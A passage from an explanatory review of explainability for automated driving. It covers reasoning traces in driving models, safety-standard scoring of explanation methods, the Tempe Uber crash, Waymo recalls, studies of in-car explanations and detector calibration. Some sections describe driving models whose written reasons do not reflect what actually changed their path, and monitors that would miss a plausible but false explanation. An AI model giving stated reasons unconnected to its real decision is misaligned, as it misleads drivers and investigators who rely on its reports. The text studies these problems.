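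By the paper's definition, each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points of the path. This makes it eight times the typical deviation at a single point, so 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres and 4.1 to about half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any distance over 5 metres as unsafe and write that it could carry a car across several lanes, but at that threshold the typical deviation is only about 0.6 metres. The ratio of 5.3 between the two distances is unaffected, since both are divided by eight.

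The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between how often a disturbance changed the trace and how far it moved the path, based on eight data points, one for each disturbance. Across individual runs, the correlation was 0.53. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that neither figure shows that the trace guides the path, since noise could disturb both separately.

The researchers had added the disturbances themselves, so they knew why the output had changed and could compare the actual cause with the stated reasons. In one case, the output changed from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane", and the stated reason was that no other road user needed attention. Nothing in the trace indicated that the image was poor, and it expressed as much confidence in a clear lane for corrupted images as for clean ones.

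### Do written reasons improve the driving?

NVIDIA claims that training a model with reasoning traces improves its driving. On difficult scenes with route information, a model trained with traces came within 0.868 metres of the human driver's path, measured by the best of six attempts. A model trained on paths alone came within 0.994 metres, so the traces improved the result by about 12%. But a third model, which output only brief manoeuvre labels such as "steer left" before the path, came within 0.928 metres, which means about half of the gain came without any stated reasons.

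In simulation, the car left the road in 11% of 75 difficult scenarios when the model wrote reasoning traces and in 17% when it did not. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA presents as a 25% reduction. That is a difference of about one scenario, and the margins of error are 2 and 3 percentage points. NVIDIA has also used the model to drive a test car in city traffic without human intervention, but does not compare it there with a version that gives no reasons.

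These comparisons use separately trained models, so the benefit could come from training with reasons rather than from writing them while driving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used one trained model and switched off the trace by limiting the text to a single token. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. They point out that this changes the amount of text as well as its content, and that a proper control would use dummy text of the same length.

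Manalu and colleagues ran a test close to that control when they replaced the trace with dots. For Alpamayo-R1, deleting the trace moved the path by 0.219 metres more than a paraphrase did, but replacing it with dots moved it by only 0.027 metres. Much of the benefit that Priyadershi and Frtunikj found may therefore come from having any text there, whatever its content. The comparison isn't exact, because Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved, not whether it got worse.

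Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found even less benefit. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples with reasons written by GPT-4.1, and trained several models with different parts of the data left out. Leaving out the reasons made little difference to planning scores, but leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation goal lowered them sharply. A model given only the motion and navigation goal as text, without images or reasons, planned as well as the complete model or better.

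That is alarming for a car that has to stop for pedestrians, though the cause may lie as much in the scoring as in the models. In ordinary traffic, a car's recent motion and its destination predict much of what it will do in the next few seconds, so a model that relies on them can score well on a test. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its trace. Their own edits suggest that this dependence varies from model to model.

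Written reasoning may also help less as models improve. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that it helped weaker models in driving and robotics, but made no difference to stronger ones or made them worse.

### Using the trace as an alarm

A trace that does not guide the path could still be useful if it changes when the path goes wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested this by treating every changed trace as an alarm. Of these alarms, 83% coincided with a deviation over their 5-metre threshold, and they caught 65% of such deviations. Under the heaviest noise, 27% of the runs that stayed below the threshold also set off the alarm.

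A car on the road could not use this alarm in its current form, because the car would have no clean image to compare with the disturbed one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the traces of successive moments instead, but they have not tested this. Each frame also took them 8 to 15 seconds, on an older processor than the one in NVIDIA's speed test.

In a later NVIDIA study, Priyadershi and colleagues split each trace into an action, a target and a reason. At least one of the three changed in only 48.4% of the quarter of disturbed runs with the largest deviations. In one run, the researchers altered the brightness of the image as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. The path deviated by 32 metres, more than twice the threshold for the top quarter, but the trace did not change.

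A monitor can instead compare the trace with the path, which requires no clean image. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this approach and notes a practical difficulty. The trace usually refers to things in the scene, such as a parked van, while the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to translate between them before it can detect a conflict. It could then catch a trace that describes a move to the left when the path goes right. But it would miss a false explanation that matches the path, such as a trace that gives a pedestrian as the reason for stopping when the car is really responding to the brake lights ahead.

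## Which explanations can serve as safety evidence

An explanation that passes every fidelity test can still be the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. For example, a heat map that correctly shows which pixels a detector used can't show how much rain raises the miss rate. In their 2026 study, Priyadershi and colleagues focused on whether a method's type of output could ever meet a safety standard's requirements, however well engineers apply the method.

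### From clauses to scores

The argument starts from a passage in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles. It describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency, which causes an error in the learned component that can then spread through the system. For the man in the raincoat, rain might reduce contrast, causing the system to miss him and plan a path through him. SHAP would instead return a ranked list of factors, perhaps with rain first and darkness second. Better software might improve the ranking, but it still wouldn't show how one event leads to the next.

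The team searched ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the AMLAS guidance for clauses that call for explanatory evidence, and turned them into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life. They then scored SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations, reasoning traces, structural causal models and causal tracing on each criterion, counting causal tracing as a second causal method. A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it cannot.

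Hazard identification has four criteria:

- The output contains a directed chain from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.
- It gives the size of the effect.
- It controls for confounding, as when rain makes wipers look dangerous.
- It lists the triggering conditions.

On the first criterion, a structural causal model gets 2 points because its graph consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation gets 1, because it shows a single path at a time, and SHAP gets 0. Over all four criteria, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap for a stage is the difference between the best causal and the best non-causal score, divided by the maximum:

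(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%.

| Stage | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | Causal methods lead by 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Tie |
| Data management | 3 | Causal methods lead by 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Reasoning traces lead |
| Verification | 2 | Tie |
| Monitoring in use | 3 | Tie |
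| Incident investigation | 4 | Causal methods lead by 50% |

Causal methods have no advantage at four of the seven stages. Monitoring, for example, needs a quick signal that something is wrong, and reasoning traces and structural causal models both score 4 out of 6 at that stage. The team considers SHAP admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only. Across all 19 criteria, structural causal models score 35 out of 38, counterfactual explanations 17, reasoning traces 15, SHAP 14 and Grad-CAM 7.

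These scores rate only the type of output. As the team acknowledges, a graph with its arrows in the wrong places gets the same 2 points as a correct one. A high score therefore means that a method could provide the evidence, but a certifier would still have to check whether it did.

### What "causal" means in a standard

The verdicts depend on how one reads the standards' clauses. When a standard calls for a cause-and-effect analysis, Priyadershi and colleagues interpret this in Judea Pearl's sense, as requiring evidence of the effect of setting a condition. An engineer could also read it as requiring a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to harm. The team acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less. ISO/PAS 8800 lends their reading some support by listing causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, though listing a technique does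 not make it compulsory.

Some criteria also follow the standards more closely than others. For hazard identification, the team inferred two criteria, effect size and control of confounding, from clauses that do not state them in those words. Without these two, the structural causal model would score 4 out of 4 and no non-causal method could score more than 3. The gap could then be as small as 25%, just under the threshold. This objection affects the other two verdicts less. Incident investigation would keep a gap of at least 33% without its one inferred criterion.

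The team wrote the criteria, chose the methods and scored them. They checked that all three verdicts stay the same if any one score changes by a point. But a team that favours causal methods would probably favour them in several scores at once, and two changes could lower incident investigation to 25% and data management to 17%. They plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods blind, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

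All four authors work for NVIDIA, and they tested the methods on NVIDIA's driving data and one of its models. The scores don't seem to promote the company, since the reasoning traces that its driving models produce scored well below structural causal models. The bigger concern about the authors' affiliation is that the study tested no other company's models.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the standards require evidence from the safety analysis as a whole and do not require an explanation method to supply it. Engineers have long used their knowledge of a design to draw cause-and-effect chains by hand, which is not one of the six methods.

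### The pilot

An admissible method can still perform poorly. In the team's own pilot, the fitted structural causal model described earlier recovered only three of the seven types of disturbance, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips recovered all seven.

The fitted model failed partly because of its settings. The algorithm draws an arrow only if a statistical test finds a strong enough relation. With a looser threshold, fog also appeared in the graph. Motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor were still missing at the loosest setting the team tried. Their effects were smaller, and the columns recording them were at least 92% zeros, which gave the test little information. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that the test was too weak, since the simple comparison showed that the effects exist. A safety engineer who had only the graph could easily have concluded that rain was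 harmless.

The simple comparison is an experiment, so it yields an effect size without confounding. The study undersells it by describing it as correlational and recommending it for screening. The comparison would probably earn full marks on those two hazard criteria, which alone would put it ahead of the best non-causal method in the study. However, it does not show how the disturbance leads to the bad path, and it covers only conditions that somebody thought to try.

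Results were worse for incident investigation, where the team trained a model to identify a disturbance from its effects. The model was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always giving the most common answer.

In the run near a stop signal, altered brightness shifted the path but not the reasoning trace. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors. The structural causal model's data included the brightness change because the researchers had recorded it there, but the anomaly the model detected by itself was a symptom further down the causal chain. The method nevertheless has full marks for telling root causes from symptoms, one of the four criteria for incident investigation.

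### The crash in Tempe

Investigators of a fatal crash found a root cause without using any of the six methods. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car driven by Uber's developmental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that does not assign blame, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash.

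The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
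| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane, and from its past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or, once her class had stayed the same for a moment, that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle.

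The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the woman on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, its engineers had made the software hold back for one second then, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. When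 it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, a collision was unavoidable within the braking limits, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften a crash. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows where the time went. At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet, or 74 metres, from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres a second. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

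20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²

which is less than half of Uber's limit. At 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left, it needed more than 8 m/s². The one-second delay made things worse, but the software had already used up the distance in which ordinary braking would have been enough.

The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash is a clear case of functional insufficiency. But the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's own crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Even a perfect explanation of the software would have covered only part of what caused the crash.

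### How the investigators knew

The classifications and predicted paths in the timeline are intermediate outputs that Uber's software recorded as it passed them from perception to planning. The investigators combined them with knowledge of how the software worked. The rule about discarded history was a design decision that Uber's engineers could state, so nobody had to infer it from data.

This evidence does well on the four criteria for incident investigation. It shows that the fault was in path prediction and that the late braking was largely a symptom. It identifies the triggering condition, a person crossing where the designers had not allowed for one. It also pointed to repairs, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when that could only reduce the impact. Priyadershi and colleagues are right that an investigator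 needs a causal chain, and in Tempe the design and the logs provided one without any loss of statistical power.

The investigation also drew on a counterfactual about the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system active, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The true results may be worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and was run by the company that made the braking system.

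The timeline records each change of class but does not show what in the lidar data made the system classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object the next. An attribution method might have helped find the cause. Uber could repair the prediction step without knowing the cause, since a system that keeps an object's history is less sensitive to such changes.

The evidence also depended on Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company supplied a summary of the relevant data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Representatives of Uber and Volvo were in the working group with the NTSB's investigator. The investigators checked Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. They could not check the classifications this way, because Volvo's pedestrian detection had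 been off.

### What an end-to-end model would leave to read

If the car in Tempe had run a VLA like Alpamayo-R1, its log could have contained the camera images, the car's own motion, a sentence of reasoning and the planned path. Unless the designers had added them as extra outputs, the log would have had no classification of the woman and no forecast of where she was going, and most of the timeline above would be missing.

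The sentence would be a poor replacement. If it read "keep lane, no other road user needs attention", investigators could not tell whether the network had failed to detect the cyclist or had detected her and planned badly. If it mentioned a cyclist, they would still have to show that the words had influenced the path.

The investigators could, however, run experiments. If a company had kept the exact version of the model, its inputs and the random numbers used in planning, it could replay the last six seconds repeatedly. They could remove the bicycle from the images, brighten the street or move the woman onto a crosswalk, and see whether the car braked. Such tests would give good evidence about which features of the scene mattered, provided the edits introduced no artifacts. The Tempe logs did not offer this kind of evidence, since they recorded only what happened.

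But the experiments would not identify a faulty step. Uber's engineers could find the rule that discarded the history and change it. In an end-to-end network, any comparable loss of information would be spread over many parameters, and the usual remedy would be retraining, which can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The failed diagnosis in the NVIDIA pilot points to the same difficulty but probably exaggerates it, because investigators with the camera images could see fog or glare for themselves.

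### Later cases from Waymo

Recall reports from the robotaxi company Waymo show that root-cause evidence is still uneven. Waymo writes these reports itself and files them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

Some of them clearly separate perception from decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. Detection worked, but the decision was wrong. Others are vaguer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains why seven cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction on a single day in May 2026. It blames wrong priorities among hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults with different remedies, and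 Waymo's update addressed both.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 gives the most detailed account of a software decision. Waymo's cars had stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then driven on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions sometimes indicated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, which triggered an older feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses. The feature had not previously caused the problem. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. By 17 November, the company had updated all affected vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

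This account names a change, a mechanism and a fix, which is about as much as an investigator could hope for, but cars kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

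The recorded exchange shows that a human assistant gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. This sequence differs from the earlier incidents, though it would have looked the same to a bystander. The record doesn't show why the system needed to query the assistant or why the assistant answered wrongly, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March 2026.

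On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. The original diagnosis may still have been correct for the cars it described, and the later incidents may have had other causes. NHTSA intends to determine what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

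## Explanations for drivers and passengers

Someone in a moving car may have only seconds to use an explanation, whereas crash investigators can spend months on one. The explanation a person needs in the car depends on their role. SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in when necessary, sometimes without warning. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within its ODD, so the people inside are passengers. Some companies also employ remote operators, who answer a car's questions or take control from elsewhere.

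| Person | What an explanation has to achieve for safety |
|---|---|
| Driver who must take over | Attention to the road while the automation works, and a timely takeover when it fails |
| Passenger who cannot | A correct expectation of what the car will do next, so that nobody grabs the wheel or opens a door at a bad moment |
| Remote operator | A correct decision about a scene that the operator sees only through the car's sensors |

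All three also need the right degree of reliance. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it beyond its limits, and people who trust it too little leave it unused. An explanation that raises trust is therefore an improvement only if trust was too low.

### Saying how or why the car acts

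*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car would act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

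The researchers recorded six measures of safe driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The messages had a significant effect on only one, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. This happened 2.81 times on average for students who heard only how the car would act, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard how it would act and why. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge and so take less care with the steering, which was still their job.

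The statistical support for this result is modest. With six independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A common correction divides the threshold by six, which gives 0.8%. The reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 1.1%, so the result would narrowly miss the corrected threshold.

The students who heard both how the car was acting and why drove most safely but felt worst, which Koo and colleagues attribute to the amount of information. Students accepted the car more readily when they heard a reason. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would probably give only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead".

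### Before or after the action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) studied the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. In one drive, a voice explained the car's action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In another, the explanation came within a second after the action. The car gave no explanation in a third drive and asked for permission to act in the fourth.

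Participants gave the highest trust ratings when the car explained an action before taking it. But the average rating for the two drives with explanations, one before the action and one after, was not significantly higher than the rating with no explanation. Asking for permission did not raise the ratings either, and participants judged that car less intelligent than the one that explained itself and then acted. The drives also had different events, such as slowing for an oversized vehicle in one and changing lanes around a stopped truck in another, which may account for some of the difference in trust.

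Mental workload and anxiety did not differ significantly between the drives. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, which left little room for explanations to reduce it. The researchers had told participants not to take control, so the experiment did not test takeovers. Du and colleagues cite a study by Körber and colleagues in which hearing an explanation after a takeover request improved people's understanding of the reasons but did not significantly raise their trust.

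Explaining an action seven seconds ahead also requires the car to predict its own actions that far in advance. At 20 metres a second, a car covers 140 metres in that time. It can announce a detour or a slow truck at that distance, but not that it will brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van.

### When the car misses the hazard

A car can't warn its driver about a hazard it hasn't detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such silent failures in *From Awareness to Intent*, with 48 drivers in a motion simulator of a Level 2 car. One group had a windscreen display that drew coloured boxes around everything the car had detected. A second saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. Half of each group drove in daylight and half at night.

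Every driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Either the box around the hazard was missing or the planned path ran straight through the hazard, and no alarm sounded. After each event, the drivers rated their trust and their situation awareness, meaning how well they had perceived and understood the scene. The table shows the significant differences from the group without a display.

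| Display | Awareness (ratings from 2.3 to 7) | Trust (ratings from 0 to 91) | Direct effect on successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Planned path | Not significant | +15.5 | Not significant |
| Both | Not significant | +20.8 | Not significant |

Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events. Darkness and hidden hazards made successful takeovers less likely, but the type of display had no significant direct effect. The study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it may have missed one.

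A second analysis found an indirect benefit. All three displays were associated with higher awareness, which was linked to more successful takeovers. But the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

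The rise in trust is more worrying, because the drivers were rating a car that had just failed. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, higher trust was associated with less attention to monitoring. Even a small loss of attention could matter. Suppose a fleet has 100 silent failures a year and its drivers catch 95 of them. If a reassuring display led them to catch only 90, the uncaught failures would double from 5 to 10, even though the cars failed no more often.

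A good takeover also requires more than reacting in time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures reaction time, the objective quality of the manoeuvre and the driver's own view of it. Wang and colleagues paused the simulation as soon as a driver braked or steered beyond a set limit, so a driver who swerved into oncoming traffic would have counted as a success.

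### Wrong explanations

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of bad explanations when the car drives well. In the online study, 232 people watched videos of simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scenario, the car braked for a pedestrian. The first version gave this explanation, the second gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third said the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

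| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving even though the driving was the same. This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may be a sensible reaction, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also predict her path wrongly, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Confidence fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

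The participants could see the pedestrian, so they could easily spot the error. They would have had no clue if the car had named the pedestrian while actually responding to brake lights. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Obvious errors thus make people rely on a car less, while plausible ones may not change how much they rely on it, or may even make them rely on it more. Plausible errors are therefore more dangerous for a driver who is supposed to catch the car's mistakes.

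Accurate reports of what the car perceives can also make passengers more anxious. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) had 39 people ride as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator. They heard either vague explanations, which concealed what the car had misidentified, or specific ones, which revealed few or many such errors. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. The effect of vagueness is less clear. The researchers report in their abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but in their introduction that specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety.

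Some of these errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, may be harmless, and a passenger who can't intervene gains little from hearing about them. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that a remote operator could use the same information to recognise when to take control. *2.8 Explainability*, guidance by Omeiza and Kunze, describes a car that continuously sends its position error to an operations centre. If the error exceeds a limit, an alarm prompts immediate action, such as parking the car safely.

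Such an alarm shows the operator both the problem and a remedy. Waymo's remote assistant in Austin received only a yes-or-no question about the school bus and gave the wrong answer. Showing the assistant which signal was uncertain and what the car would do after a "No" might have helped. None of these experiments tested remote operators, so this is a guess.

### From the simulator to the road

Wang and colleagues gave their drivers a practice failure and then six more in a single drive. On public roads, a driver might go months without a failure and stop expecting one. The 85% success rate therefore probably overestimates success in ordinary driving, and a display may help a bored driver less than an alert one. The researchers also point out that nobody could get hurt in the simulator.

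The participants were mostly young. Koo's students were 18 to 27, Wang's drivers were 23 to 42, and the average age in Kaufman's study was under 24. Participants in the simulator studies by Koo and Du encountered the explanations for about an hour at most, which is too short to find out whether people still listen to a message after hearing it every day for a year.

Online studies are further removed from driving. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) asked 206 people to choose what they would do in a described situation, with options such as keeping their eyes on the road. Selecting that option takes much less effort than watching the road for an hour. Such studies are a poor guide to how many people would brake in time, but they can show whether people understand a message, since one that confuses them at a desk is unlikely to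 be clearer in traffic.

Experiments with language models have concentrated on trust. *What's Happening* (2025) presents a language model system that answers passengers' questions about the car's actions. In a preliminary study, 90% of testers said that explanations would increase their trust. They were predicting their own reactions, and Du's participants reported no overall gain in trust when they heard explanations. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured people's trust before they worked through three dangerous scenarios and again after they had seen a model's answers. Higher trust in either study would not show that anyone could take over driving sooner. The trust might also be undeserved, since a fluent answer can give a justification that played no part in the car's decision.

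In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used real roads to evaluate explanations meant for passengers of highly automated vehicles. They describe their method as safe, reliable and easy to adapt to other models and types of explanation. It can include real traffic and motion, which videos lack. But researchers can't let a car drive at a real pedestrian to see whether someone intervenes, so evidence on silent failures will still come mainly from simulators and test tracks.

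### The case for explaining less

A message can please people without informing them. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites earlier research in which even placebo explanations, which contain no helpful information, had positive effects. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a message by showing that passengers like it or that it makes them trust the car more.

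Extra information can also hinder drivers. In Wang's experiment, drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path reported lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both how and why in critical situations, and perhaps only why when there is no danger. These findings don't prove that drivers were overloaded, because Koo and colleagues did not measure workload and Du and colleagues found no significant change in it. Still, anyone who wants to add another message should have to show that it helps.

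For passengers, a sensible compromise is to explain on request. Omeiza and Kunze recommend letting people ask the car questions and get answers by voice, text or image. Passengers then get no explanations on an uneventful ride but can ask about a sudden stop. The kind of answer matters too. In a user study they describe, one group learned why the car had not done something else. Only this group made more positive comments about trust afterwards. It also did best on tasks that tested what people had learned about the car, except in near misses.

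Explanations on request don't help a driver during a silent failure, because a driver who hasn't noticed anything wrong has no reason to ask for one. A permanent display of detected objects suits this case better, but the driver still has to see a pedestrian before noticing that the display shows no box around him.

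## Measures of quality other than accuracy

A display that draws a box around each detected pedestrian could also show the detector's confidence score for that box. This would help a driver only if the scores roughly matched how often the boxes were correct. Engineers can check this by counting the correct boxes at each confidence level, without explaining the model. They can also measure how well a detector performs in fog, how reliably a monitor detects unfamiliar scenes, how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests covered, and how dangerous the remaining errors are.

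### Calibration

A detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 contain a real object. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct detections:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |correct_b − confidence_b|

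Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 100 detections at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

All of the error comes from overconfidence in the first group. This matters because software that combines camera and lidar detections may use the confidence scores to decide which sensor to rely on.

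*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had become worse even as classification error fell, so a more accurate network's confidence could match its actual accuracy less closely. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later evidence that some recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

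A more accurate detector for driving can still be worse calibrated. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes recordings. The lidar detector was clearly more accurate, but its calibration error was almost twice as high. The table shows the calibration errors on normal recordings and on recordings with simulated disturbances such as snow. The errors for the disturbed recordings are averages over ten kinds of disturbance at three strengths.

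| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Standard | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Standard, adjusted for unfamiliar features | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression, the standard correction, replaces each confidence score with the share of detections at about that confidence that were correct. It needs no retraining and removes most of the error on normal data. But engineers fit it to normal data, so it works less well in bad conditions, when a driver most needs to know how far to trust the detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues' adjustment helps only slightly in those conditions. It helped more when they fitted the correction in Boston and tested it in Singapore. There, the adjustment cut the camera detector's error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

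Lane lists seven weaknesses of ECE. One is that a useless model can get a perfect score. If 60% of the test images contain a pedestrian, a model that outputs "pedestrian, 60%" for every image has an ECE of zero. ECE also tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model stays the same, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 100 detections with a confidence of 0.6. Half come from daytime, with 40 of 50 correct, and half from night, with 20 of 50 correct. The bin adds nothing to the ECE because 60 of the 100 detections are correct, although the detector is badly overconfident at night. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reduces a similar problem by sorting detections by the position and size of the box as well as by confidence. Using five bins for each of these five quantities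 gives 5⁵ = 3,125 bins, many of which will contain too few detections to give a reliable figure.

For a safety case, the worst gap in ECE is that it leaves out the objects a detector missed. The detector in the first example found 140 pedestrians, and its ECE would be 0.05 whether it missed 10 others or 260. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) summarises a critique by Kuzucu and colleagues, who objected to this omission and to the measure's sensitivity to the confidence threshold. Researchers have responded to such flaws by proposing more measures. Lane counted 82 for calibration, with about ten new ones a year, so a developer can choose which to report, which is also a problem with explanation fidelity.

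### Small disturbances and bad weather

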